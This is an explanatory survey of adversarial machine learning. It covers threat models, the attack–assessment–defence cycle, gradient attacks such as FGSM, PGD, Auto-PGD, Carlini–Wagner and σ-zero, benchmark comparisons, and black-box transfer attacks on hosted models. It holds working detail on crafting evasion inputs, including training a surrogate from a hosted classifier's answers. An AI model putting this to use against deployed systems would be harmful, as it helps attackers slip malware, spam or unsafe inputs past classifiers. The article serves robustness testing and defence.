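# Adversarial Examples: Attack, Security Assessment and Defence

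## What adversarial examples are and how the three stages fit together

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, within stated limits, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The familiar cases are images. A taxonomy of attacks on AI systems by the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists stop signs that image classifiers labelled as speed limit signs, and altered images that sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes. Attackers can also alter spam e-mails, malicious programs and sound recordings for the same purpose.

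Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them. Practitioners follow a cycle of three stages: they simulate the attacks, measure how well the model withstands them before release, then strengthen the model and measure again. The cycle grew out of work on spam filters and similar detectors, before most researchers had turned to deep neural networks.

### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

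Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel values or word counts, and returns one label from a fixed set. Its parameters determine which label it returns for each input, and training adjusts them step by step using examples whose correct labels are known.

Training a model requires a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter or input value increases. During training, the designer lowers the loss by moving the parameters against the gradient. An attacker can raise the loss without changing the parameters by moving the input along the gradient.

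A made-up spam filter counts three words. Its score is s = 2 × "cheap" + 1.5 × "winner" − 1 × "meeting" − 1, which it converts into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^−s). It blocks an e-mail when p is above 0.5, that is, when s is above 0. An e-mail with one "cheap" and one "winner" scores 2.5, so p is 0.92 and the loss is 0.08. The gradient of that loss with respect to the three counts is about (−0.15, −0.11, +0.08). The spammer needs only the signs, which show that fewer "cheap"s or more "meeting"s will raise the loss. She spells the first word "che4p" and adds a line about a meeting. The score drops to −0.5 and p to 0.38, so the e-mail gets through with its offer still readable.

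### The formal definition and the size of a change

Let x be an input with correct label y, and suppose the classifier f labels it correctly, so f(x) = y. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example for x if f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Here ‖·‖ is a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. For images, every value of x′ must also be a valid pixel value.

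Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, define the idea more generally by three conditions: the change is stealthy, the model and a human agree about the original, and they disagree about the altered version. No formula determines what a person would see in x′, so researchers use the budget as a substitute for human judgement and assume that the original label y still applies if the change is small enough. That is a fair assumption for small changes to photographs, but a much weaker one for text or computer code, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers in those areas therefore often define the limits differently.

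An adversarial example can also be defined by fixing a wrong label t instead of the budget. The attacker then looks for the closest input that the model labels t, minimising ‖x′ − x‖² subject to f(x′) = t. The first attack on deep networks took this form. Fixing the budget is useful in practice because it lets us give two models the same test.

Most of the literature uses three norms. Suppose an attacker changes the four pixels of a grey image from 100, 150, 200 and 50 to 103, 150, 196 and 50. The differences are 3, 0, −4 and 0.

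- The l∞ norm is the largest single difference, here 4.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, here √(9 + 16) = 5.
- The l0 norm counts the values that changed, here 2. (It is not a norm in the strict mathematical sense, but everyone uses the name.)

The choice of norm can determine which of two changes counts as larger. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, three for each pixel. Shifting every value by 8 gives an l∞ size of 8 and an l2 size of about 443. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 leaves one glaring dot and gives a size of 255 under both norms. The dot is therefore the smaller change under l2 but more than thirty times larger under l∞. A robustness figure means little without the norm and the budget.

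The most common budget for small colour images is 8/255 in the l∞ norm. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of the original steps. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values can't go below 0.

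### The threat model

Whether a model is robust depends on the attacker it has to withstand. A threat model sets out the assumptions about that attacker. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) divides these assumptions into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

Security engineers classify an attacker's goals by the harm done. An integrity violation gets something malicious past the model while the service otherwise runs as usual. An availability violation makes the service useless to its legitimate users, for instance by flooding it with false alarms. A privacy violation extracts confidential information about the model or its data. Adversarial examples are mostly used for integrity violations.

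The attacker's goal also includes the kind of error. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label and generally succeeds less often (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*). With only two labels, as in a spam filter, the two are the same. In older security papers, a "targeted" attack is one on particular inputs, such as one specific e-mail, while an "indiscriminate" attack is one on any input. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) keeps this older sense and calls an error "specific" if the attacker needs a particular wrong label and "generic" if any wrong label will do.

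A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients directly. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Biggio and Roli define a grey-box attacker in between, who knows the type of model and the features it uses but not its parameters or training data. This attacker can collect similar data, train a surrogate model and attack that instead. Many later papers call this setting black-box. Biggio and Roli also warn against taking "zero knowledge" literally, because anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that its input is pixels and its training data is pictures of animals.

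In a white-box test, the attacker knows everything about the model. Researchers test this way because secrets leak, and a defence that works only while the parameters stay hidden is security by obscurity. The test also gives a worst case, since a less informed attacker should do no more damage. The result is a worst case only if the simulated attack comes close to the best one available.

Capability covers what the attacker can change. An evasion attack changes the inputs to a model that is already trained, and a poisoning attack changes the data from which the model learns. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference with a detector of malicious PDF files. The evasion attacker sends it candidate files, uses the verdicts to work out which attributes lead to detection, and redesigns her file to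 avoid them. The poisoning attacker adds harmless PDFs with malware-like features to the training set, so that the trained detector does not treat those features as signs of malware. Adversarial examples belong to evasion. A filter that its operator keeps retraining on incoming mail is open to both evasion and poisoning.

The attacker's capability also includes the limits on each change. For images, the limit is usually the budget ε. For malicious programs, a number alone is not enough, because the altered program must remain malicious and some features cannot change independently of others.

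### From spam filters to deep networks

The field began before 2014, the year many papers give as its start, when the vulnerability of deep networks became widely known. Biggio and Roli call the 2014 date a misconception, and Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, were still correcting it nine years later. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few wording changes could get spam past a linear filter without spoiling the message for its reader. A linear filter adds up weighted features, as the made-up filter above does. In 2005 Lowd and Meek followed with "good word" attacks, which pad spam with words typical of legitimate mail. Fingerprint readers had already failed against fake fingers made of plastic-like material. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning could be secure at all, and sorted the known attacks by whether they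 occur during training or afterwards.

Early evasion methods depended on classifiers with a simple structure. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues removed that restriction by using gradient descent to lower a malicious input's score until the classifier classified it as legitimate. Their 2014 chapter applies the method to support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin, and tests it on handwritten digits and PDF malware. The method worked on both straight and curved decision boundaries, and also for an attacker who did not know the decision function and had trained a surrogate model instead.

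Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, then found the same weakness in deep networks that were setting records in image recognition. They searched for the change to an image that most increased the network's prediction error, and found that a hardly perceptible one was enough to make the network misclassify it. More surprisingly, the same change could fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. According to Serban and colleagues (2020), the paper was also the first to use the term "adversarial examples". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) traced the weakness to how nearly linear deep networks are, rather than to their depth, and pointed out that linear classifiers have the same problem.

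### The reactive and the proactive arms race

Spam filtering shows what happens when defenders only respond to attacks. The spammer writes "che4p", the operator retrains the filter on the new spam so that it treats "che4p" as suspicious, and the spammer thinks of another spelling. Around 2005, spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where word-based filters could not read it. Defenders answered with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. The spammers added random noise to the images, which defeated both. Researchers next trained classifiers on the visual features of the images, and the volume of image spam fell. Biggio, Corona and colleagues doubt that the classifiers alone caused the decline, because image spam also took more time to make and more bandwidth to send.

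This is the reactive arms race, in which each side learns from the other's last move and the defender is always harmed by the first attack of a new kind. Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed a proactive version, in which the designer simulates likely attacks before release, evaluates their effect and develops countermeasures where needed. The three stages of the cycle come from this proposal. Ordinary testing cannot replace simulated attacks because it measures accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data. It therefore assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones, which attackers deliberately try to make false.

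Anticipating attacks mainly gains the designer time. The attacker has to spend more effort on finding another attack, so the classifier stays useful for longer, but the designer can only simulate the attackers he has thought of. Biggio, Corona and colleagues acknowledge that in certain abstract models, a defender who keeps learning from attacks can compete with one who plans ahead. That may reassure the operator of a spam filter, who can absorb some losses while retraining, but it is little help to a carmaker, because the first failure may be a crash.

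### What each stage passes on

In the first stage, the analyst specifies a threat model (the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability), writes the attack as an optimisation problem under those constraints, and solves it to produce altered inputs. In the second stage, the analyst runs the model on these inputs and records how far its performance drops, usually at several attack strengths and for attackers with different levels of knowledge. Plotting performance against attack strength gives a security evaluation curve. The designer then knows which weaknesses matter most, and can either release the classifier with its risks understood or hold it back and add countermeasures.

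In the third stage, defence, the designer changes the model or the system around it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues do not prescribe a countermeasure, because the right one depends on the application. Their assessment did suggest one for support vector machines, which is to choose settings of the decision boundary that may make evasion harder, with some loss of accuracy.

The strengthened model then has to go back to the first stage, because the old adversarial examples were made to fool the old model, and only a new attack can measure how hard the new one is to fool. Suppose the spam filter's designer adds "che4p" as a fourth word with a weight of 2. The e-mail that got through at −0.5 now scores 1.5, and the filter blocks it. Anyone who retested with the stored e-mail would conclude that the defence works. But a spammer who knows the new filter writes "ch3ap" instead, which returns the score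 to −0.5 and gets the e-mail through.

Mathematics offers no general way to end the cycle of attack, assessment and defence. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs found in some cryptography. Most mitigations are adopted because they appear to work in practice, and new attack techniques may defeat many of them. When to stop the cycle is a judgement about how much remaining risk is acceptable for the particular use.

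### Other ways of dividing the subject

Zhou and colleagues organise the same material around the attacker's progress. They borrow their five stages from advanced persistent threats, which are long, well-funded intrusions. The best-known example is Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's nuclear programme.

| Stage of an intrusion | Counterpart in attacks on a model | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Analysing why the model is vulnerable | Certifying robustness |
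| Establishing a foothold | Crafting adversarial examples | Changing how the model trains |
| Lateral movement | Extending attacks to unknown models and more inputs | Purifying inputs |
| Impediment (damage to the target) | Attacks in practical applications | Application-specific defences |
| Post-impediment (covering tracks) | Making the changes harder to notice | Detecting altered inputs |

The scheme usefully pairs each kind of attack with a defence and shows how later attacks build on earlier ones, but the analogy is loose in places. An intruder needs a foothold before moving to other systems, whereas someone with only query access to a model can begin at the third row. An adversarial example has to be inconspicuous when it is used, while an intruder deletes the logs afterwards. The sequence also has no separate step for the defender to measure how well a strengthened model withstands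 new attacks.

The two surveys led by Wu are instead organised by the stages of a model's life: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference (when the model processes new inputs). Adversarial examples occur only at inference. Backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger through the training data or process, begin earlier, as do weight attacks, which alter a finished model's parameters, sometimes by flipping bits in a device's memory. Defences against adversarial examples can also begin earlier. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) places robust architectures before training, adversarial training during it, and the detection or cleaning of suspicious inputs at inference. An organisation that first considers adversarial examples when its model is in service has therefore missed the opportunity to use the first two defences.

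The defence survey appeared in a journal in 2025 and the attack survey in 2026. In the attack survey, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude that isolated defences are insufficient against coordinated attacks at several stages. Adversarial training, for example, helps against adversarial examples but may do nothing about a backdoor planted through poisoned data. Organising the field by life cycle is more useful for deciding who must act and when, but the survey has no separate stage for assessment either. Tekeste and colleagues also follow the life cycle, but they include an evaluation stage between training and deployment.

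*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) criticises the field's habit of studying the model apart from the system around it. In ordinary computer security, no single defence has to stop every attack, because each one slows the intruder down and gives defenders time to respond. Evasion attacks often need highly visible reconnaissance, which a real operator could notice and block. But researchers commonly assume an adaptive attacker, and this convention keeps defenders from exploiting such weaknesses in attacks. The criticism also applies to the proactive cycle, because Biggio, Fumera and Roli designed it to evaluate a classifier. A designer can address part of the criticism by including in the threat model the number of queries an attacker could make before someone noticed.

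## Computing an adversarial example when the model is known

Analysts usually simulate a white-box attacker first because the model's gradient is then available. The main methods date from 2014 to 2020 and are still in the standard software libraries. Newer attacks mostly refine or recombine parts of these methods.

### The fast gradient sign method

The spammer with the three-word filter had only a few counts to change. Someone attacking an image has thousands of pixel values and must decide how far to move each one. Close to the original input x, the loss L is roughly linear:

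L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here δ is the change and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Under an l∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Applying this to every value gives

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The method moves a pixel with a tiny effect on the loss as far as one with a large effect, because the l∞ norm counts only the largest single change. Under an l2 budget, the corresponding change is proportional to the gradient g and equals ε · g/‖g‖₂.

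FGSM computes only one gradient per image. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier had an error rate of 99.9% under a budget of 0.25. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This budget is eight times the usual 8/255 for colour images, but people can still read the digits easily because they are almost pure black and white.

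### Why many small changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and decides by the sign of its score. It gives one example a score of 3. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 moves every input value by 0.0314 in the direction that lowers the score. The score drops by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.0314 = 3.14, to −0.14, and the decision flips. With only 100 inputs and the same starting score, the drop is 0.31 and the decision does not change. In general the drop is ε·m·n, where ε is the budget, m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. The l∞ size of the change is ε for any number of inputs.

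Random noise does much less damage. If every input moves up or down by 0.0314 at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically shifts by about 0.1 × 0.0314 × √1,000, or 0.1. The deliberate change shifts the score about 32 times as far with 1,000 inputs, but only 10 times as far with 100. A classifier with many inputs can therefore handle noisy photographs and still fail against an attacker.

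*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* concluded that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is enough to cause adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) disagreed. The comparison above holds the score at 3 while the number of inputs changes. If the weights and inputs keep the same distribution, the original score also grows with n. The classifier with 100 inputs would then start with a score of about 0.3, and a drop of 0.31 would flip its decision too.

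Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, first on images of 28 by 28 pixels and then on versions enlarged to 200 by 200, which have about 50 times as many pixels. In both cases, the classifier failed on 99% of the test digits once the typical change reached about 0.16 per pixel. They also built a problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half, so moving an image along the gradient changes only the right half, which turns grey and eventually the opposite colour. By then, a person would change the label too.

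The linear explanation therefore cannot predict which problems will have adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin propose instead that a decision boundary can tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary. The tilt barely reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs but brings the boundary very close to them. Their mathematical analysis covers only linear classifiers, so it does not establish whether this explanation holds for deep networks.

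Measurements on deep networks are also evidence against the linear explanation. Many of these networks consist of linear pieces joined at sharp bends. According to *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, and a network bends more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM can still succeed, since it only needs the loss to rise, but the bends limit how much a single long step can do. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, FGSM's error rate stayed between about 63% and 69% as the budget rose from 2 to 32 colour steps.

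### Projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take many short steps and compute a new gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual test of robustness. The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending on its negative. Under an l∞ budget it runs as follows:

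1. **Random start.** Add to each input value a random number between −ε and ε, keeping the result a valid pixel value.
2. **Step.** Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every value by the step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. **Projection.** Return any value that is now more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value, and keep all values within the valid pixel range.
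4. **Repetition.** Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. **Restarts.** Run the whole procedure again from other random starts, and count the attack as successful if any run changes the label.

Suppose a pixel has the value 120, the budget ε is 8 and the step size is 2. A random start puts the pixel at 125. One upward step takes it to 127 and a second to 129, which projection reduces to 128. If the gradient's sign later changes, the pixel can decrease again. FGSM is the special case with no random start and a single step of size ε.

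Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, compared the two attacks on a small MNIST network, using 20 PGD steps of 0.01.

| Budget ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% | 9.5 |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% | 27.7 |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% | 21.9 |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.3 |

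FGSM and PGD reduce accuracy by almost the same amount at small budgets, where the linear approximation is good. At a budget of 0.15, the network is nearly twice as accurate under FGSM as under PGD.

PGD can still stop at a local maximum, where no small move raises the loss but a more distant point might have a higher loss. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for a two-layer network, the method reaches a local maximum in a reasonable number of steps with high probability. The proof does not show that this maximum is the highest, and practical networks have many more layers.

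Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, often as far apart as random points within the budget, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find points with much higher loss, so a network that resisted PGD would resist all such attacks.

Restarts can nevertheless change a robustness figure. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), an attack with 100 steps and no restarts lowered a model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images. Some of the difference may come from the smaller sample. The result is still compatible with Mądry and colleagues' finding, because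 a slightly higher loss is enough to change the predicted class of an image that already lies near the boundary.

A few restarts may be enough to compare two models. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reran PGD with three random starts per image on several image models. The attacks succeeded more often, but the models with differential attention remained at least as vulnerable as the standard ones.

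### Choosing the step size and the loss

If the steps are too short, the attack cannot use its whole budget. In Hummel and colleagues' test, 20 steps of 0.01 could move a pixel by at most 0.20, so with a budget of 0.30, a pixel that started at the lower edge could not get back to its original value. If the steps are too long, pixels jump from one edge of the budget to the other and the attack never settles. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) found that attacks without restarts are highly sensitive to step size, and proposed drawing it at random as an alternative to restarts that takes little computation.

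Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed the choice altogether. Their Auto-PGD begins with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the budget, and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. With 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The algorithm halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

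- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. Each update also keeps part of the previous movement (momentum), which steadies the early long steps. The user chooses only the number of steps, and a larger number automatically allows longer exploration before the search narrows.

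The choice of loss can matter more than the step size. PGD normally uses the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. A network calculates this probability from raw scores called logits, one for each label. If the correct label has a logit of 10 and two wrong labels have 6 and 2, the loss is about 0.02 and its gradient is usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the network's decisions, but the probability of the likelier wrong label falls to about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which rounds to zero in single precision. The gradient also becomes zero, which is one form of gradient masking, and PGD has no direction to follow.

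An attacker can avoid the problem by working with the logits directly. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. In the example it is −4 before the multiplication and −400 after it, and it becomes positive only when the label changes. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) also divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. It gives −4/8 = −0.5 in both cases, so rescaling the network does not change it.

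Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 models with defences against l∞ attacks. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Carlini and Wagner's loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary PGD setting | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

On average, replacing cross-entropy lowered the measured accuracy by four to five points, while the automatic step size lowered it by one or two. The effects varied widely across models. On one, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 79.67% with cross-entropy but only 41.16% with a version of DLR that targeted nine wrong labels in turn. Auto-PGD was less effective than the best fixed step size on some models, mainly those with masked gradients, where the extreme step of 2ε worked best.

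These results also bear on Mądry and colleagues' conjecture. Better gradient attacks did exist, but the gain on their own CIFAR-10 network was modest. The targeted version of Auto-PGD reduced the network's accuracy under attack from the reported 47.04% to 44.28%. Two versions of Auto-PGD now make up half of AutoAttack, a widely used test suite.

### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which maximise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. A minimum-norm attack instead minimises ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y. For the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, the smallest successful l∞ change is 3/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.03, or 7.65 colour steps. A fixed-budget attack needs separate runs to show that 7 steps fail and 8 succeed, whereas a minimum-norm attack returns 7.65, which determines the result for every budget.

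Gradient descent cannot solve the minimum-norm problem as it stands, because the label either changes or does not, and such a condition has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty in their original attack on deep networks. As Zhou and colleagues give it, the attacker picks a wrong label t and minimises

c‖x′ − x‖² + L(x′, t)

over all valid images x′. The attack takes its name, L-BFGS, from the general-purpose optimisation algorithm that solves this problem. A large constant c keeps x′ close to the original but may prevent the attack from reaching t. A small c makes success easier but allows an unnecessarily large change. The attack was too slow to generate examples throughout training, which was one reason for developing FGSM.

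DeepFool, published by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard in 2016, avoids the constant through geometry. It treats the classifier as linear near the current point and estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong label k:

(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₂

Here z_y and z_k are the logits of the correct label and of k. DeepFool moves to the nearest estimated boundary, recalculates, and repeats until the label changes. For the linear classifier, the gradient has an l2 length of 0.1 × √1,000 = 3.16, so the distance is 3/3.16 = 0.95 and one step is enough. On a curved boundary, DeepFool stops at the first crossing it finds, which may not be the closest. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which improves on this with random restarts and a backward step towards the original image.

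Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty in 2017 but used logits instead of probabilities. In its untargeted l2 form, their attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_y − max z_k, 0)

where max z_k is the highest wrong logit. The second term falls to zero once the label is about to change, so the attack gains nothing from making the model more confident in its error. The constant c now multiplies the misclassification term, and a larger c therefore favours success over closeness.

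The linear classifier shows why c is hard to choose. If we treat its score of 3 as the gap between the two logits, moving a distance d towards the boundary makes the objective d² + c(3 − 3.16d), which is smallest at d = 1.58c. With c = 0.3, the search stops at a distance of 0.47, where the score is still 1.5, so the attack fails. It reaches the boundary, at 0.95, only when c is at least 0.6. For an input with a score of 1, a c of 0.2 would be enough. On a real network, a very large c makes the search erratic and prone to overshooting, so the attacker has to search for a suitable c for each input. Most implementations allow 10,000 steps by default and make several runs.

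This effort made the attack effective against early defences. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) notes that it could fool networks protected by defensive distillation, a training method that other attacks could barely defeat. The design also influenced later work. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) treats attacks as combinations of interchangeable parts, such as random restarts and the optimiser. One optimiser is Adam, which adapts the step size for each value and often finds adversarial examples faster than plain gradient descent.

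### σ-zero and the smallest number of changes

The l0 norm is harder to minimise. Making a change slightly smaller does not alter the number of changed values until the change reaches exactly zero, so the norm gives gradient descent no guidance. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, an attack presented at a conference in 2025, replaced the count with a smooth approximation:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

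A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to this sum, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. The attack divides the sum by the number of inputs, so it never exceeds 1, and adds it to a misclassification loss. That loss is at least 1 while the model is correct and 0 once the model is wrong. The search therefore alternates between crossing the boundary and reducing the number of changes, and needs no constant c.

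Smoothing alone tends to leave tiny changes on every input feature, so after each step σ-zero removes any change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3. It raises the threshold when the current example fools the model and lowers it otherwise. It also rescales the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, and shortens its steps over time.

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on 18 models. On a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist sparse attacks, it changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 colour values, compared with 52 for the best of the other fast attacks. A slower attack changed a median of 34 but took 5.28 seconds per image, compared with 0.43 for σ-zero. On ImageNet, the slower attack took around 180 seconds or more per image, while σ-zero took less than 6. The l0 norm does not limit the size of each change, so the altered pixels may be plainly visible.

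### Comparing attacks at equal cost

New attacks are usually published with evidence that they outperform older ones, but the comparisons often use different models, code and amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks in the same way, on five CIFAR-10 models and up to four ImageNet models. The implementations came from six public libraries and the attacks' original developers.

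AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image. An ordinary PGD step uses one forward pass to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so the limit allows 1,000 steps. Software wrapped around the model counts the passes and returns zero gradients once the limit is reached. AttackBench keeps the smallest successful change found, even if the attack would have returned a later, larger one. Fixed-budget attacks divide their passes among ten searches at different budgets.

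To score the attacks, Cinà and colleagues first took the smallest change that any attack had found for each image. These best results give a curve of accuracy against budget, which serves as the reference. Let B be the clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. An attack's score is

(B − area under its own curve) / (B − area under the reference curve)

If B is 9, the reference area is 4 and the attack's area is 5, the score is 4/5, or 80%. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best known result on every image. The final score is the average over the models.

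| Norm | Closest to the best known result, CIFAR-10 | Closest to the best known result, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero (98.4%) | σ-zero (99.8%) |
| l1 | PDPGD (93.2%) | Auto-PGD (98.0%) |
| l2 | DDN and Auto-PGD (92.9%) | DDN (at least 98.1%) |
| l∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD (97.6%) | Targeted Auto-PGD (99.2%) |

The l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. DDN, from 2019, chooses the direction of a change separately from its size, shrinking the change when the attack succeeds and enlarging it when the attack fails. PDPGD, from 2021, adjusts the balance between closeness and misclassification as it runs. No attack reached 100%, so combining several gives a better estimate of a model's robustness than using the best one alone.

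Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient, so its size does not affect the length of a step. None of the winners uses a fixed step size. Older methods did worse. Under l∞ on CIFAR-10, FGSM scored 62.9% and one version of DeepFool scored 46.8%. Carlini and Wagner's attack scored only 62.5% under the same norm, but this result is less conclusive because the 2,000-pass limit allowed much less searching over c than the usual settings do.

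Different implementations of the same attack could also score very differently. Under l1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library, scored about 26%. The ART version made five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its allowance before it could try smaller budgets. In an ordinary test with no such limit, the extra starts could have helped.

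On ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% under l∞, compared with 97% for the version in another library, AdvLib. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used DLR. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) therefore advise practitioners to check an implementation's restarts and loss function before using it to judge a model.

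## Attacking a deployed model through its outputs or a substitute

Most companies that offer a model let outsiders send it inputs and read its outputs but keep its parameters private. PGD and the other gradient attacks cannot run directly on such a target. An attacker can instead compute adversarial examples on a substitute model and submit them to the target. She can also estimate the target's gradient from the probabilities it returns or, if it returns only a label, trace the boundary between right and wrong answers.

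### Transfer from a surrogate

In a transfer attack, the attacker needs no prior access to the target. She runs a white-box attack such as PGD on a surrogate model and sends the resulting adversarial example to the target. She does the computation on her own machine and queries the target once per example.

An attacker can download a surrogate model or train one. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) trained a surrogate for a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. They sent the classifier 6,400 images, used its answers as training labels for their own network, and crafted adversarial examples against that network. The hosted classifier misclassified 84% of them. An attacker needs to make these queries only once, however many examples she crafts afterwards.

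Transfer works because models trained for the same task learn similar relations between inputs and labels, so their gradients partly agree. In the earlier linear classifier, which has 1,000 weights of 0.1 or −0.1, FGSM with a budget of 8/255 lowered the score of 3 by 3.14 because the attacker knew the sign of every weight. If she instead takes the signs from a surrogate that agrees with the target on 750 of the weights, the 250 wrong moves cancel 250 of the right ones. The score then drops by 500 × 0.1 × 0.0314 = 1.57, and the decision doesn't change. With a budget of 16/255, the drop is 3.14 again and the decision flips. If the surrogate agrees on only half the signs, the right and wrong moves cancel completely and the score doesn't change at any budget.

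How well adversarial examples transfer depends on the pair of models. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reports results for examples computed on one version of CLIP, a public model that matches images with captions. In a retrieval test, they succeeded 83.5% of the time against another version of CLIP but only 32.0% of the time against ALBEF, a model of a different design. Examples that transferred well from one model to another did not guarantee good transfer in the reverse direction. A failed attack from a single surrogate is therefore weak evidence that the target is robust.

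Targeted attacks transfer less easily than untargeted ones, which only need to cause some wrong label. Two models with similar boundaries around "dog" may still assign different labels to images just outside them. Liu, Chen and colleagues found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2017) that targeted examples made on one ImageNet model almost never kept their target label on another. When they attacked several surrogate models at once, many of the resulting examples did keep it.

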